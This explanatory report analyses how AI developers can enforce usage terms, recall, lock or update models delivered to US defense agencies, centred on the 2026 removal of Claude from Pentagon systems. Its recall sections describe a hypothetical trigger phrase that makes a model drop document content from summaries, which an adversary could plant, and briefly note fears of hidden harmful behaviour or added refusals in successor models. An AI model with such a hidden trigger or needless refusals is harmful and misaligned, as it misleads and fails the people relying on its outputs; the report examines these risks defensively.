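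*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) is probably the best guide to what happens when secrecy keeps a court from deciding a contract dispute. The Navy canceled a stealth aircraft, the A-12, in 1991 and claimed that its two contractors had defaulted. The contractors replied that the government had withheld knowledge about stealth that it should have shared. Because the courts couldn't examine that defense without exposing secrets, the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been on the day the suit began, and the contractors kept the payments they had received.

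A developer in the same position would keep its license fees, and the agency would keep the model and go on using it. Asserting the privilege would therefore do the agency little harm in a dispute over use. It might hurt the agency more in a dispute over unpaid fees, because the developer could prove those with ordinary invoices.

An even older rule bars lawsuits over secret espionage agreements. It probably doesn't apply to the main Pentagon AI contracts, which the department has announced publicly, but it might apply to a separate secret agreement with an intelligence agency.

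### Whether anyone owns copyright in weights

A copyright claim also requires that weights be copyrightable, which no court seems to have decided. US copyright requires a human author, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a computer-generated image. A developer's staff choose the training data and design the process, but a computer sets the value of each weight. The government could argue that an automatic process produced the weights, or that they are purely functional. The developer could answer that its staff's choices shaped the result, and that weights serve as part of a computer program, which copyright protects.

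A developer could also rely on copyright in the software that runs the weights, to the extent that people wrote it. If the agency copied that software outside its license, the developer would have a more conventional claim. But the agency might be able to run the same weights with different software.

The developer should register its copyright before suing. Bitmanagement applied for registration nine days before filing its complaint. In 2026, a health-records company lost a claim against the government because it couldn't show valid registrations for its software, according to Law360's *Lack Of Valid Copyright Sinks Claims Against Government, Federal Circuit Agrees* (2026).

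### Testing OpenAI's right to terminate

Under an ordinary procurement contract, a company that stops work too soon over a government violation can end up in breach itself. As Trope explains, the standard disputes clause requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" while a dispute is pending and to obey the contracting officer's decisions. OpenAI says that "as with any contract", it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government violated the terms, but that comparison is misleading for contracts with this clause.

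The clause may not cover a claim that the government broke a usage ban. It applies to disputes "arising under" the contract, which lawyers have traditionally taken to mean disputes that another clause can resolve. But when officials consider continued performance vital to national security, as they might well for an AI model on classified networks, they can use an alternate version that also covers disputes "relating to" the contract.

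OpenAI may not be subject to either version. Its prototype deal appears to be an other transaction agreement, so the duty to keep working applies only if the two sides wrote it in. The statement could therefore be correct, but OpenAI has not published a termination clause, and the published excerpts don't show what counts as a violation, who decides whether one has occurred, or whether the government gets time to correct it.

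Stopping work would also be risky for OpenAI, which would probably have to act on incomplete evidence. If a court later found no violation, OpenAI could owe the government the extra cost of finding a replacement. Stopping can also hurt a company's performance record, which officials consult when they award new contracts. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, when more than 3,000 employees asked it to. Google finished the contract, didn't seek another and went on to win other defense work.

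Termination would have different effects under each delivery form:

| Delivery form | What termination ends | What the agency could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | The service, once the developer closes the account | Use the answers it has saved |
| Classified cloud | The service, if every prompt has to pass through the developer's software | Run the copy, if it or the cloud company can bypass that software |
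| Prime contractor's platform | The contractor's right to supply the model, if their agreement allows this | Run the delivered copy |
| Government-owned machines | The agency's permission to use the model, unless its license is irrevocable | Run the delivered copy |
| Published weights | The license, if its terms allow this | Run any copy it has downloaded |

Even if the agency can still run a copy, terminating the license could make the developer's claim more valuable. Before termination, the agency is a paying licensee that has misused the model. Afterwards, it may have no license, so a court would have to price all its use of the model. If the agency had been paying $2 million a month and kept using the model for 18 months after termination, the developer could reasonably claim about $36 million. This larger claim is available only if the license is revocable and copyright protects the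 weights or the program that runs them. The agency could still keep using the model and pay later.

### One breach from discovery to judgment

Suppose a developer supplies a model through a prime contractor's platform. Its license allows use only on condition that nobody uses the model for mass surveillance of Americans. A Pentagon office then uses the model to search purchased phone records for everyone who attended three political rallies, and nobody outside the office knows.

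Fourteen months later, a newspaper reports the search. The developer writes to the contractor, which replies that it can't see the office's prompts and may not discuss its customer's work. The department says the search was lawful and wasn't mass surveillance. The developer has no contract with the department, so it registers its copyright and files a claim under section 1498 six months after the article. The dates in the table are based on the assumption that the case then moves as fast as Bitmanagement's.

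| Stage | Length | Time since the search |
|---|---|---|
| Search remains secret | 14 months | 14 months |
| Letters, registration and filing | 6 months | 20 months |
| Evidence, secrecy disputes and trial | 33 months | 53 months |
| Ruling on infringement | 5 months | 58 months |
| First appeal | 17 months | 75 months |
| Ruling on damages | 21 months | 96 months |
| Second appeal | 26 months | 122 months |

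The developer's case would take just over 10 years, and may take longer. 4DD sued in August 2015 and still had no final award when the Federal Circuit ruled almost 11 years later. If the judge decided infringement and damages together and nobody appealed, the developer could have a judgment in a little under five years, but by then the agency would probably have replaced the model several times.

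The developer could lose before the court considers damages. The judge might find that weights have no copyright, that breaking a surveillance ban has too little to do with copying to count as copyright infringement, or that the case can't continue without secret evidence. If the developer won on all three, the government would argue that a license without the ban would have cost the same, which could leave the developer with an award of $750, far less than its legal fees.

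A settlement would be quicker, and section 1498 lets the head of a department settle a copyright claim before any suit. 4DD's negotiations with the government took about seven months, but the government had not acknowledged all of its copies when 4DD agreed to the price. This developer could ask for something more useful than money, such as a written promise not to repeat the search or a right to inspect records. But if the newspaper had reported the search 40 months after it took place, the developer would have learned of it too late to have a copyright claim.

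## Retiring a delivered model or taking it back

A developer that wins damages from the government still hasn't got its model off the government's machines. "Retiring" or "recalling" a model can mean several things:

- Ending support means that the developer stops answering questions about the model and stops supplying new versions. The copy runs as before.
- Ending permission means that the license expires or the developer terminates it. The copy still runs, though using it may now be unlawful.
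- Disabling a copy means making it unable to produce answers. The weights may still be on the disk.
- Deleting it means erasing the weights from every machine, backup and spare drive.
- Proving deletion means giving the developer good evidence that no copy is left.

The developer can end support on its own. It can end the government's permission to use the model only if the license allows this, and the standard defense license is irrevocable. To disable the model or take it back, the developer needs access to the machines or the cooperation of someone with access, unless it built a lock into the copy before delivery.

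### Retirement on the developer's own servers

A developer usually retires a model it hosts by announcing a date, pointing customers to a newer model and then no longer sending prompts to the old one. It doesn't have to delete the weights, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve those of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Customers who only sent prompts never had a copy to delete.

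A developer can also withdraw a hosted model at short notice. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most advanced models, on national security grounds. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers.

Some of the people who lost access worked for the government. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter. One said some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) had learned they would lose Mythos 5. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions "under prior arrangements". It is not public who holds the weights of those versions. The NSA may have its own copies, or it may reach them through a separate service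 that the controls didn't affect.

Anthropic has no way to shut down Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems, so even a government order to do so would have achieved nothing. The Pentagon or its contractors would have had to switch the model off themselves.

### Why a developer might want a copy withdrawn

A developer might find a serious flaw after delivery, such as a phrase that makes the model ignore the rest of any document containing it. The developer would then have to train a replacement and, until the replacement was ready, would want the agency to switch off the old copy or restrict its use.

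The developer might also discover that the model can do something dangerous that earlier tests missed, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. Switching the copy off would not be enough, because a thief who stole the file could run it. The developer would want the agency to delete the weights and prove that it has done so. Every extra copy is another that could be stolen, so a developer has some reason to want old copies deleted even when nothing is wrong with them.

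If the government breaches the terms, the developer may care most about ending its permission to use the model, which can increase what the developer could later claim in court. If the developer has a better model to offer, ending support for the old one may be enough. That would save the cost of keeping staff who know the old model, though the developer could still be blamed if it made a bad mistake years later.

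### Why an agency might keep it

An agency that has tested a model on its own work and built procedures around it has good reasons to resist losing it. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. A replacement model also has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network.

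Users also have to adjust. People who have worked with a model for months know which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worries that after a switch they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

An agency could therefore be right to keep a flawed model for a while. Suppose the flaw spoils one answer in 5,000. After a switch, users who are still learning the new model's habits would miss one additional error in 1,000 answers for two months. If the office gets N answers a month and all the errors are equally serious, the number of months after which switching pays off is

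(2 × N/1,000) ÷ (N/5,000) = 10

If the flaw appears only by chance, an office that plans to drop the model within 10 months would do better to keep it until then. But if an enemy could trigger the flaw on purpose, for instance by planting the phrase in documents it expects the agency to collect, the old model could fail on the reports that matter most.

Ongoing military operations are another reason to delay withdrawing a model. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026), citing CBS News, reports that sources said the Pentagon had used Claude in operations connected with the Iran war after President Trump ordered the phase-out. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Amodei called it a priority that forces not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations".

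An agency may also distrust the successor. It has tested the old copy and knows that copy can't change on its own. The new model might refuse more requests or, as the government argued about Anthropic in court, contain something harmful that tests don't catch. An agency that believed this would also distrust a recall notice, especially if it couldn't reproduce the flaw the notice described.

### Locks that a developer can build in

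A developer could deliver the weights encrypted, or scrambled, and keep the key, a short secret number needed to unscramble them. But the chips have to work with unscrambled weights, because methods for calculating directly on encrypted ones are far too slow for a large model. The developer therefore has to release the key to the machine whenever the model starts. While the model runs on an ordinary machine, an administrator can copy the unscrambled weights from memory. If the developer later withholds the key, the model can't restart, but a running model will continue, and the administrator's copy will work indefinitely.

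Encryption is more useful for deletion. If the weights have only ever been stored on disk encrypted, destroying every copy of the key makes all the files useless at once, including forgotten backups. Federal guidance on erasing storage devices accepts this method under certain conditions.

A developer can also issue keys that expire. The program that loads the model checks the date and stops once the key has expired. This suits isolated networks, because a courier can bring each new key. If a key lasts T days and the developer decides at a random time to stop renewing it, the copy runs for another T/2 days on average and T days at most. With 90-day keys, the average is 45 days, and three networks need about 12 deliveries a year. With 7-day keys, the average falls to 3.5 days, but the networks need about 156 deliveries a year, and a late one could stop the model in the middle of an operation.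 The holder also controls the clock on an isolated network, so it could set the date back to keep using an expired key.

To reduce its dependence on the holder's honesty, the developer can ask the hardware to prove which software it is running, a technique called remote attestation. When the machine starts, a chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The developer sends a random number that it has never used before, and the chip returns

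signature = Sign(k; fingerprint, random number)

where k is a secret key that the manufacturer placed inside the chip. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip produced the answer, and the random number shows that the answer is new. The developer releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint belongs to an approved program, such as one that enforces the expiry date and can't export the weights. This tells the developer about one machine at one moment. It reveals nothing about a second machine in the next room.

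Confidential computing is designed to prevent the weights from being copied out of memory. The processor and the AI chip keep the decrypted weights in a protected area that the machine's administrator can't read. NVIDIA has offered this on data-center AI chips since its Hopper generation. Combining it with attestation and expiring keys comes closest to a real recall, because the agency can run the model but not copy it, and the model stops working when the developer stops renewing the key.

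The table shows what each lock assumes.

| Lock | Network access | Physical possession |
|---|---|---|
| Key released at each start | A link to the developer whenever the model restarts | Administrators don't copy the weights from memory |
| Expiring key | None between renewals, if someone can bring the new key | The holder doesn't change the clock, alter the program or copy the weights |
| Remote attestation | A short exchange with the developer, which someone could carry in and out by hand | Nobody has extracted the chip's secret key |
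| Confidential computing | None while the model runs, but attestation beforehand | Nobody who can open the machine can read the protected memory |

These locks work best against a dishonest administrator or a thief who breaks in over the network. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated several such systems, and chip makers generally don't promise to stop an attacker who can open the machine. A state can open its own machines at any time and give its specialists years to extract secrets from them. It also controls whether the developer's staff can enter the building.

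A state can also refuse the lock at the outset, which is easier. Its security staff examine a model before it goes onto a classified network, and they would probably object to one that stops working unless a company renews a key. The Pentagon justified excluding Anthropic partly by claiming that the company could disable Claude, so a developer that built in such a lock would confirm that fear.

An agency might accept a lock if its own security office held the keys. This arrangement would protect the developer against stolen drives and careless contractors, but not against the agency itself. It is not public whether the copy of o3 at Los Alamos has any lock.

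### Showing that a copy is gone

A developer is unlikely to get the delivered copy of its model back. Security rules generally treat a drive as classified once someone has connected it to a classified system, so the agency would keep or destroy it. The developer can realistically ask only for deletion and some evidence of it.

The usual evidence that a government has deleted a model is a certificate signed by an official. The certificate is only as reliable as the official's knowledge of where the copies are, which may be incomplete. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Classified systems also make backups automatically, and an office may have copied the model to a test machine that nobody listed.

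Cryptographers have proposed a stronger test for a single device. The developer sends enough random data to fill the device's entire storage and then asks for parts of it back. If the device returns them all correctly, it has no room left for the weights. The test works only if the developer knows how much storage the device has, and it can't rule out a copy on another device.

Someone could also search a whole network for the weight file's fingerprint. This would find exact copies but miss any that the agency had fine-tuned. The contract would have to specify whether the agency must also delete altered versions, adapters, and any new models it has trained on the old one's answers. The General Services Administration's drafts already include a deletion duty, but it applies to the developer, which must delete custom work it did for the government.

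A developer that suspects misuse should also be careful about asking for quick deletion. In the 4DD software case, the court penalized the government for destroying evidence by deleting copies. The developer would want the logs, and perhaps one sealed copy of the model, preserved before the government deletes the other copies.

### The 180-day order to remove Claude

The customer ordered the one large removal on the public record. Hegseth announced on February 27, 2026 that Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for no more than six months, to allow a "seamless transition". In a March 5 memorandum, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the memorandum covered all the department's systems and networks, the lists and markets through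 which it buys technology, and all its contracts with defense companies. Amodei, who had already offered to help with a removal, said in early March that the two sides had discussed a smooth transition in case they couldn't agree.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and within a week the Treasury no longer had any Anthropic models available. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. In most of these cases, the agencies seem to have closed accounts or blocked connections, which takes little time and doesn't delete weights stored on someone else's machines.

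The legal basis of the Pentagon's order soon became less clear. On March 26, the district court temporarily stopped the Pentagon from carrying out one supply chain risk designation, but expressly allowed it to move to other AI suppliers by lawful means. The D.C. Circuit never suspended a second designation, made under another law, and upheld it on September 25, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The Pentagon was therefore free to remove Claude throughout, but it is uncertain whether the order's 180-day deadline still bound anyone after March 26.

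The Pentagon missed the deadline. Michael estimated that about a tenth of its classified work was still on Claude on September 10, nine days later. Offices first had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software that used it, and its replacements had to pass security review. These steps probably took longer than replacing the model itself. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones".

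Michael's figure also counts work rather than copies of the weights. An office can move its work to ChatGPT or Grok and still have the Claude weights on its disk, and Vincent quotes nothing from Michael about deletion. No public document seems to show how many copies existed, who erased them or whether anyone checked the backups. Anthropic may not even have ended the government's permission to use Claude. The government argued in the California case that the company's federal contracts were still in place, though the judge attributed this to the injunction.

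Meanwhile, parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models or adopted new ones. The reported use in the Iran war didn't break the president's order, because it came within days of the order and so fell inside the phase-out period. The NSA is a clearer exception. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two sources, that the agency was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, while Pentagon leaders were still calling the company a supply chain risk. According to news reports cited by the district court, NASA was deploying Mythos at around the same time, less than two months after it had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services. In September, an official with access to the Pentagon's own AI portal told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and did in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems.

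The Pentagon therefore took more than six months to stop relying on Claude, even though it wanted to stop and Anthropic was willing to help. A recall could be quicker if the same developer supplied the replacement, because the surrounding software could stay mostly unchanged. But an agency that didn't want to give up its model could easily take longer than the Pentagon did.

### A flaw in a model on three isolated networks

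Suppose a developer's engineers find that a certain phrase makes their model omit everything after it from a summary. Anyone who knows the phrase can put it near the top of a document to keep the rest out of the summary. Government users run this model on three networks with no outside connection, and the weights contain no mechanism for blocking their use. The first network is in a cloud company's classified data center, the second belongs to an intelligence agency, and the third is a prime contractor's platform, where the contractor has fine-tuned its copy.

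| Step | Who has to agree | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | Developer | It has no copy of the contractor's altered version to test |
| Warn the holders | Developer, and the contractor for the third network | Few of its engineers have clearances, and it may not know who runs each copy |
| Reproduce the flaw on each network | Each network's testers | They have other work, or the altered copy behaves differently |
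| Switch the model off or restrict it | Officials in charge of each mission | An operation depends on it |
| Filter the phrase out of documents | Whoever runs the safety stack | The filter misses variations, or works well enough that nobody hurries to replace the model |
| Train and deliver a replacement | Developer | The fix makes the model worse at something else |
| Test and approve the replacement | Cloud company, contractor and agencies | It fails a comparison with the old model, or refuses more |
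| Delete the old copies | Administrators of each network | Someone needs a copy as evidence, or nobody knows where the backups are |
| Confirm the deletion | Each agency | The contract doesn't require it |

The developer controls only the first and sixth steps. It can send a warning, but a description of how to hide information from an intelligence agency's model is sensitive, and the agency may classify it. The engineers who understand the flaw best may then be unable to discuss its effects with the people exposed to it.

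The developer also has to decide what to tell everyone else. Its commercial customers would want to know about the flaw, and the developer can replace the model on its own servers as soon as the new one is ready. But if it publishes the phrase, foreign intelligence services can use it against any government copy that is still running.

Suppose the developer needs four weeks to train a replacement, and the three networks then need 3, 10 and 24 weeks to approve it. The developer would have to keep the phrase secret for 28 weeks to protect the last network until it switched. The developer could shorten this by telling customers that the old model has a serious flaw without describing it, though a capable adversary might then look for the flaw and find it.

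With 90-day keys, each copy would have stopped working within 90 days of the developer's decision not to renew, even if its holder had ignored the warning. But two of the three networks would then have lost the model before they had a replacement. Including training, the second network needs 98 days (14 weeks) and the third needs 196 days (28 weeks), so the developer would probably have renewed their keys.

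Deletion is the least certain step. If each network has one copy in use, one for testing and two backups, there are 12 copies in all. With a 95% chance of finding and erasing each one, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are gone is

0.95¹² ≈ 54%

If the networks' operators had kept a list of every copy from the day of delivery, the chance for each network might rise to 99%, and the chance for all 12 to about 89%. A developer could require such a list in the original contract, along with a named contact on each network who is cleared to receive a warning and has the authority to act on it.

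## Updates and engineering support as leverage

A developer that can't get a delivered model back can still refuse to supply the next one. The agency's copy stays as it was on the day of delivery while newer models improve, so sooner or later the agency will want an update. On this view, the developer keeps real influence because it can attach conditions to the update or withhold it. The argument needs five premises:

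1. The agency needs the next version.
2. No rival can replace the developer in time.
3. The developer may lawfully withhold the next version.
4. The developer is willing to withhold it.
5. The agency can't obtain the next version by other means.

All five have to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only about a third. The developer would also have to learn of a breach before it could use its leverage in response.

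### Why each update is a new model

Engineers patch an ordinary program by finding the faulty lines, rewriting them and sending customers a small file. They can't patch a model this way, because its answer to a prompt depends on billions of weights at once, and training that corrects one answer also shifts weights that affect others. A developer could send only the differences between the old weights and the new ones, but the result would still be a different model, which might make new mistakes, so Anthropic replaces Claude outright on the Pentagon's systems. Some small problems don't need a new model, because whoever runs the filters and standing instructions can change those separately.

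The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement model as a new product, comparing its answers with a baseline and with people's answers, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. This testing reduces the developer's leverage, because the Pentagon can judge ChatGPT or Grok with the same prompts and human answers it uses to judge a new Claude. A customer that tests its updates properly has already done part of the work of switching.

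The approval process also gets the agency used to working with older models. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and the agency takes three months to approve each one. The model in use is always between three and seven months old. If the developer withheld its next release, the agency's users would notice nothing until at least three months after the planned release date. Approval can take much longer. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil took almost seven months from announcement to approval. An agency may even prefer to skip an update, since the government came to see updates themselves as a risk.

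### What embedded engineers add

Suppose a model keeps leaving dates out of its summaries of intercepted messages. Agency staff can rewrite the prompts and check the software that feeds in the messages. If neither helps, the cause is probably in the training, and only the developer knows what data it used and which tests it ran. An engineer from the developer can find out whether other customers have the same problem and whether a fix is coming and, as far as secrecy rules allow, can turn the failures into training examples for the next version. Agency staff can't do this with the weights alone, even if they are excellent programmers.

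People outside the AI company can do much of the remaining work. Palantir's Maven Smart System relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report. The Pentagon's developers had also built their own agents (programs that use a model to carry out several steps) to search large amounts of data. Anthropic is itself spending $100 million to train 10,000 deployment engineers by the end of 2027, including staff from Accenture and Deloitte, which both do a lot of government work.

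If a developer withdrew its engineers, the agency would mainly lose a way to get its problems fixed in the next version of the model. Threatening to withdraw them therefore gives the developer fairly little leverage beyond what it already has from threatening to withhold that version.

### How quickly a frozen copy falls behind

A model will answer the same prompts as well after two years as it did on the first day, so it becomes outdated only in comparison with newer models.

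METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An update in January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time for models since 2023 at about 4.3 months. If the newest model can handle tasks of length H, a copy that is t months older can handle tasks of length

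H × 2^(−t/D)

where D is the doubling time in months. The table assumes that the newest model can handle 16-hour tasks, an invented but plausible figure.

| Age of the copy | Task length if D is 7 months | Task length if D is 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| New | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 months | 9 hours | 6 hours |
| 12 months | 5 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 24 months | 1 hour 30 minutes | 20 minutes |

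Suppose a military cyber unit wants its model to search a large program for security flaws, which takes a skilled person eight hours, and to write a script that sorts log files, which takes one hour. At the slower rate of progress, a 6-month-old copy has a better than even chance at both jobs. A 12-month-old copy is reliable enough to be worth trying only on the script, and a 24-month-old copy still has a slightly better than even chance at the script. At the faster rate, a 6-month-old copy would probably fail at the security search, and a 24-month-old copy would probably fail at both jobs.

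These figures are rough. METR has few tasks long enough to test the strongest models well, and succeeding half the time is a low standard. In its 2025 paper, the tasks a model could complete 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those it could complete half the time. The figures are also for software work, so they may be a poor guide to how well an old model translates or summarizes.

The gap matters most for long tasks and for contests with an opponent that has a newer model. Anthropic lists cyber operations among Claude's uses at the Pentagon, along with intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, and operational planning. A unit defending a network with a two-year-old model could be at a serious disadvantage if the attacker's model is new. The gap matters much less for summarizing a 10-page report or listing the names in it. A model that did these tasks well in 2025 still does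 them well, and analysts can put recent documents in the prompt to make up for what the model doesn't know.

In early 2026, much of the Pentagon's classified use seems to have been of this simpler kind. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent carrying out tasks by itself. After the order to remove it, staff went back to doing some data searches by hand in tools such as Microsoft Excel. An old copy of Claude would have been far better than that, so an agency that keeps its copy loses much less when a developer withholds an update than the Pentagon lost by removing Claude.

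The software around a model can also matter more than the model's age. The official who worked much faster at home with Claude told Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no API access, no way to build agents and no link to an email inbox. A newer model would not have added any of these features.

An agency can often manage with a model 6 or 12 months old, and with a much older one for simple work. Its need for updates will probably grow as it gives models longer tasks.

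### How long replacing Claude took

Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026. In Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, a defense official said Claude had been the easiest to deploy on networks powered by Amazon Web Services, the largest supplier to the Pentagon's joint cloud program. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, while xAI worked with Oracle and OpenAI mainly with Microsoft. Some of Anthropic's advantage therefore came from its cloud partner, and a rival could overcome that part without building a better model.

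Estimates of how long a replacement would take ranged from minutes to 18 months because people were estimating different things. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave one in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), and Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, gave another.

| Task | Estimate | Who gave it |
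|---|---|---|
| Swap one model for another on a classified network | Minutes | Scientific American |
| Start moving operations in Iran off Claude | More than a month | Stanley |
| Get an equally powerful tool onto classified networks | Three months or longer | People familiar with the dispute |
| Replace everything Claude did | 12 months or longer | People familiar with the dispute |
| Certify a new system in place of an existing one | 12 to 18 months | Saunders |

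Besides swapping the model, engineers had to change how data reached it, rework data sharing with intelligence agencies that relied on Claude, and check that the replacement behaved as the military expected. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven.

Users also had to learn a new model, and some resisted. One technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows, and developers didn't want to lose the agents they had made. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay the switch, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. An IT contractor complained that Grok often gave different answers to the same question. Nobody seems to have published data on how long users took to regain their earlier productivity, so it is hard to separate the effort of retraining people from that of rebuilding software.

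Units that did not yet depend on Claude could drop it at once. On March 20, a Marine Corps colonel said the service would not use it in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

Rivals signed agreements much faster than they replaced Claude. xAI won approval for classified use in the last week of February, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. By April, generals were calling small AI firms that the Pentagon had paid less attention to before, according to Stone's *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026). On May 1, nine weeks after the exclusion, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies.

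But signing an agreement didn't give the Pentagon a working substitute for Claude. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that sources doubted Grok was a like-for-like replacement. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems.

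Emil Michael estimated 195 days after the exclusion that 90% of classified work had moved. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar speaks for a contractor that had to make the change work, and he may not know about systems that Palantir doesn't run. Still, the move seems to have taken six to eight months, longer than the lowest estimates but much less than 18 months. The Pentagon may have sped up its security reviews, or the longest estimates may have been for systems that it could leave mostly unchanged.

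Michael also said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He had an incentive to say so, but even if the replacements were somewhat worse, they were good enough for the department to go ahead with them during a war.

A developer's leverage from updates is limited by how long a customer needs to switch to another developer's model. If a frozen copy remains useful for a year and switching takes eight months, the agency can replace the developer before the missing updates do much harm. Claude's removal was harder because the Pentagon set itself a deadline and planned to stop using its existing copy. If a developer only withheld updates, the agency could keep running the old copy while it switched.

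### Whether a developer may withhold the next version

Whether a developer owes its customer new versions depends on the contract. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was for two years. It is not public whether Anthropic promised new models in that agreement or to its partners. A developer that withholds a new version its contract requires could be in breach, especially if it must keep performing during a dispute. Once the contract ends, the developer can ordinarily decline to sign another.

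The Defense Production Act could limit that freedom, which is why Hegseth threatened to use it. The law lets the government require a company to accept orders and fill them ahead of others. But under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject such an order if the customer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that it had never supplied a Claude without the two bans. The government could have answered that it was asking for the same model under a different contract. Hegseth never used the law, so no court has had to decide between these arguments.

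Even if a court sided with the government, it would be hard to force a developer to do good work. An order might get the agency a model the developer had already finished, but it would be much less effective at getting engineers to spend months training a new one for a customer they had refused to serve.

### Whether a developer would withhold it

A large developer can afford to lose a defense contract. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million, while its annual revenue in February was $14 billion, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. Anthropic also says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue on principle by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

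But the government can make refusal cost the company much more than the contract. A senior Pentagon official told Axios that separating from Anthropic would be "an enormous pain" and that the department would make sure the company faced consequences for it. Anthropic estimated that the designation and related restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, at least 10 times the contract's maximum value. Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

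Anthropic also doesn't seem to have threatened to hold back updates. Its offers to help with the removal and Amodei's concern for troops in combat suggest the opposite. In April it briefed officials on its new Mythos model before releasing it outside the company. It later gave government partners access and committed substantial resources to securing critical software, free of charge to national security customers. A company using its next model as leverage would have asked for something in return, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic did.

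Other developers might be less accommodating, but any American developer that withheld a better model from soldiers in a war would face the same criticism, and many of its employees would probably object. Refusing to start new work is easier to defend than refusing to improve a model that troops already use.

### Other ways to get a better model

An agency might get the next version through a cloud company or prime contractor instead of the developer. That company may have the right to supply new versions under its own agreement, unless the developer can end it. One part of the government may also have access when another doesn't. The National Security Agency (NSA), for example, used Mythos Preview while the Pentagon was removing Claude. The Pentagon couldn't have copied Mythos Preview to its own networks without permission, and if the NSA reached the model only through Anthropic's servers,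 it had no copy to share.

An agency could also fine-tune its copy, and the Pentagon's guidance aims for systems that can improve without the original supplier. But fine-tuning rarely makes a model as capable as one a generation newer. To build a model comparable to the newer one, the agency would need a frontier developer's training data, researchers and computing power.

Open-weight models limit how far an agency can fall behind without the developer's updates. If the best ones are less than a year behind the leading closed models, as the *International AI Safety Report* found in 2025, then an agency whose copy is more than a year old could probably download something better. It would have to find a model with an acceptable origin and license and put it through the same security tests. The developer's leverage is therefore strongest for tasks that need the very latest model and weak for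 tasks an open model can do.

### What Anthropic gained from being hard to replace

Being hard to replace gave Anthropic less leverage in February 2026 than might be expected. It mainly gained time. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, while many civilian agencies stopped using it within days. Michael also kept negotiating. He emailed Amodei new contract language on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, and wrote that "we are very close here".

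Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's next model, on April 17, less than two months after President Trump had ordered agencies never to do business with the company again. This is the best evidence for the leverage argument, because officials wanted a new capability they couldn't get elsewhere. But the talks didn't restore Anthropic's Pentagon business.

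The Pentagon never accepted the two bans Anthropic wanted in a new contract, and being valuable may have made the company's position worse. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude because the department needed it. When the D.C. Circuit considered whether to suspend the second designation, it was reluctant to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

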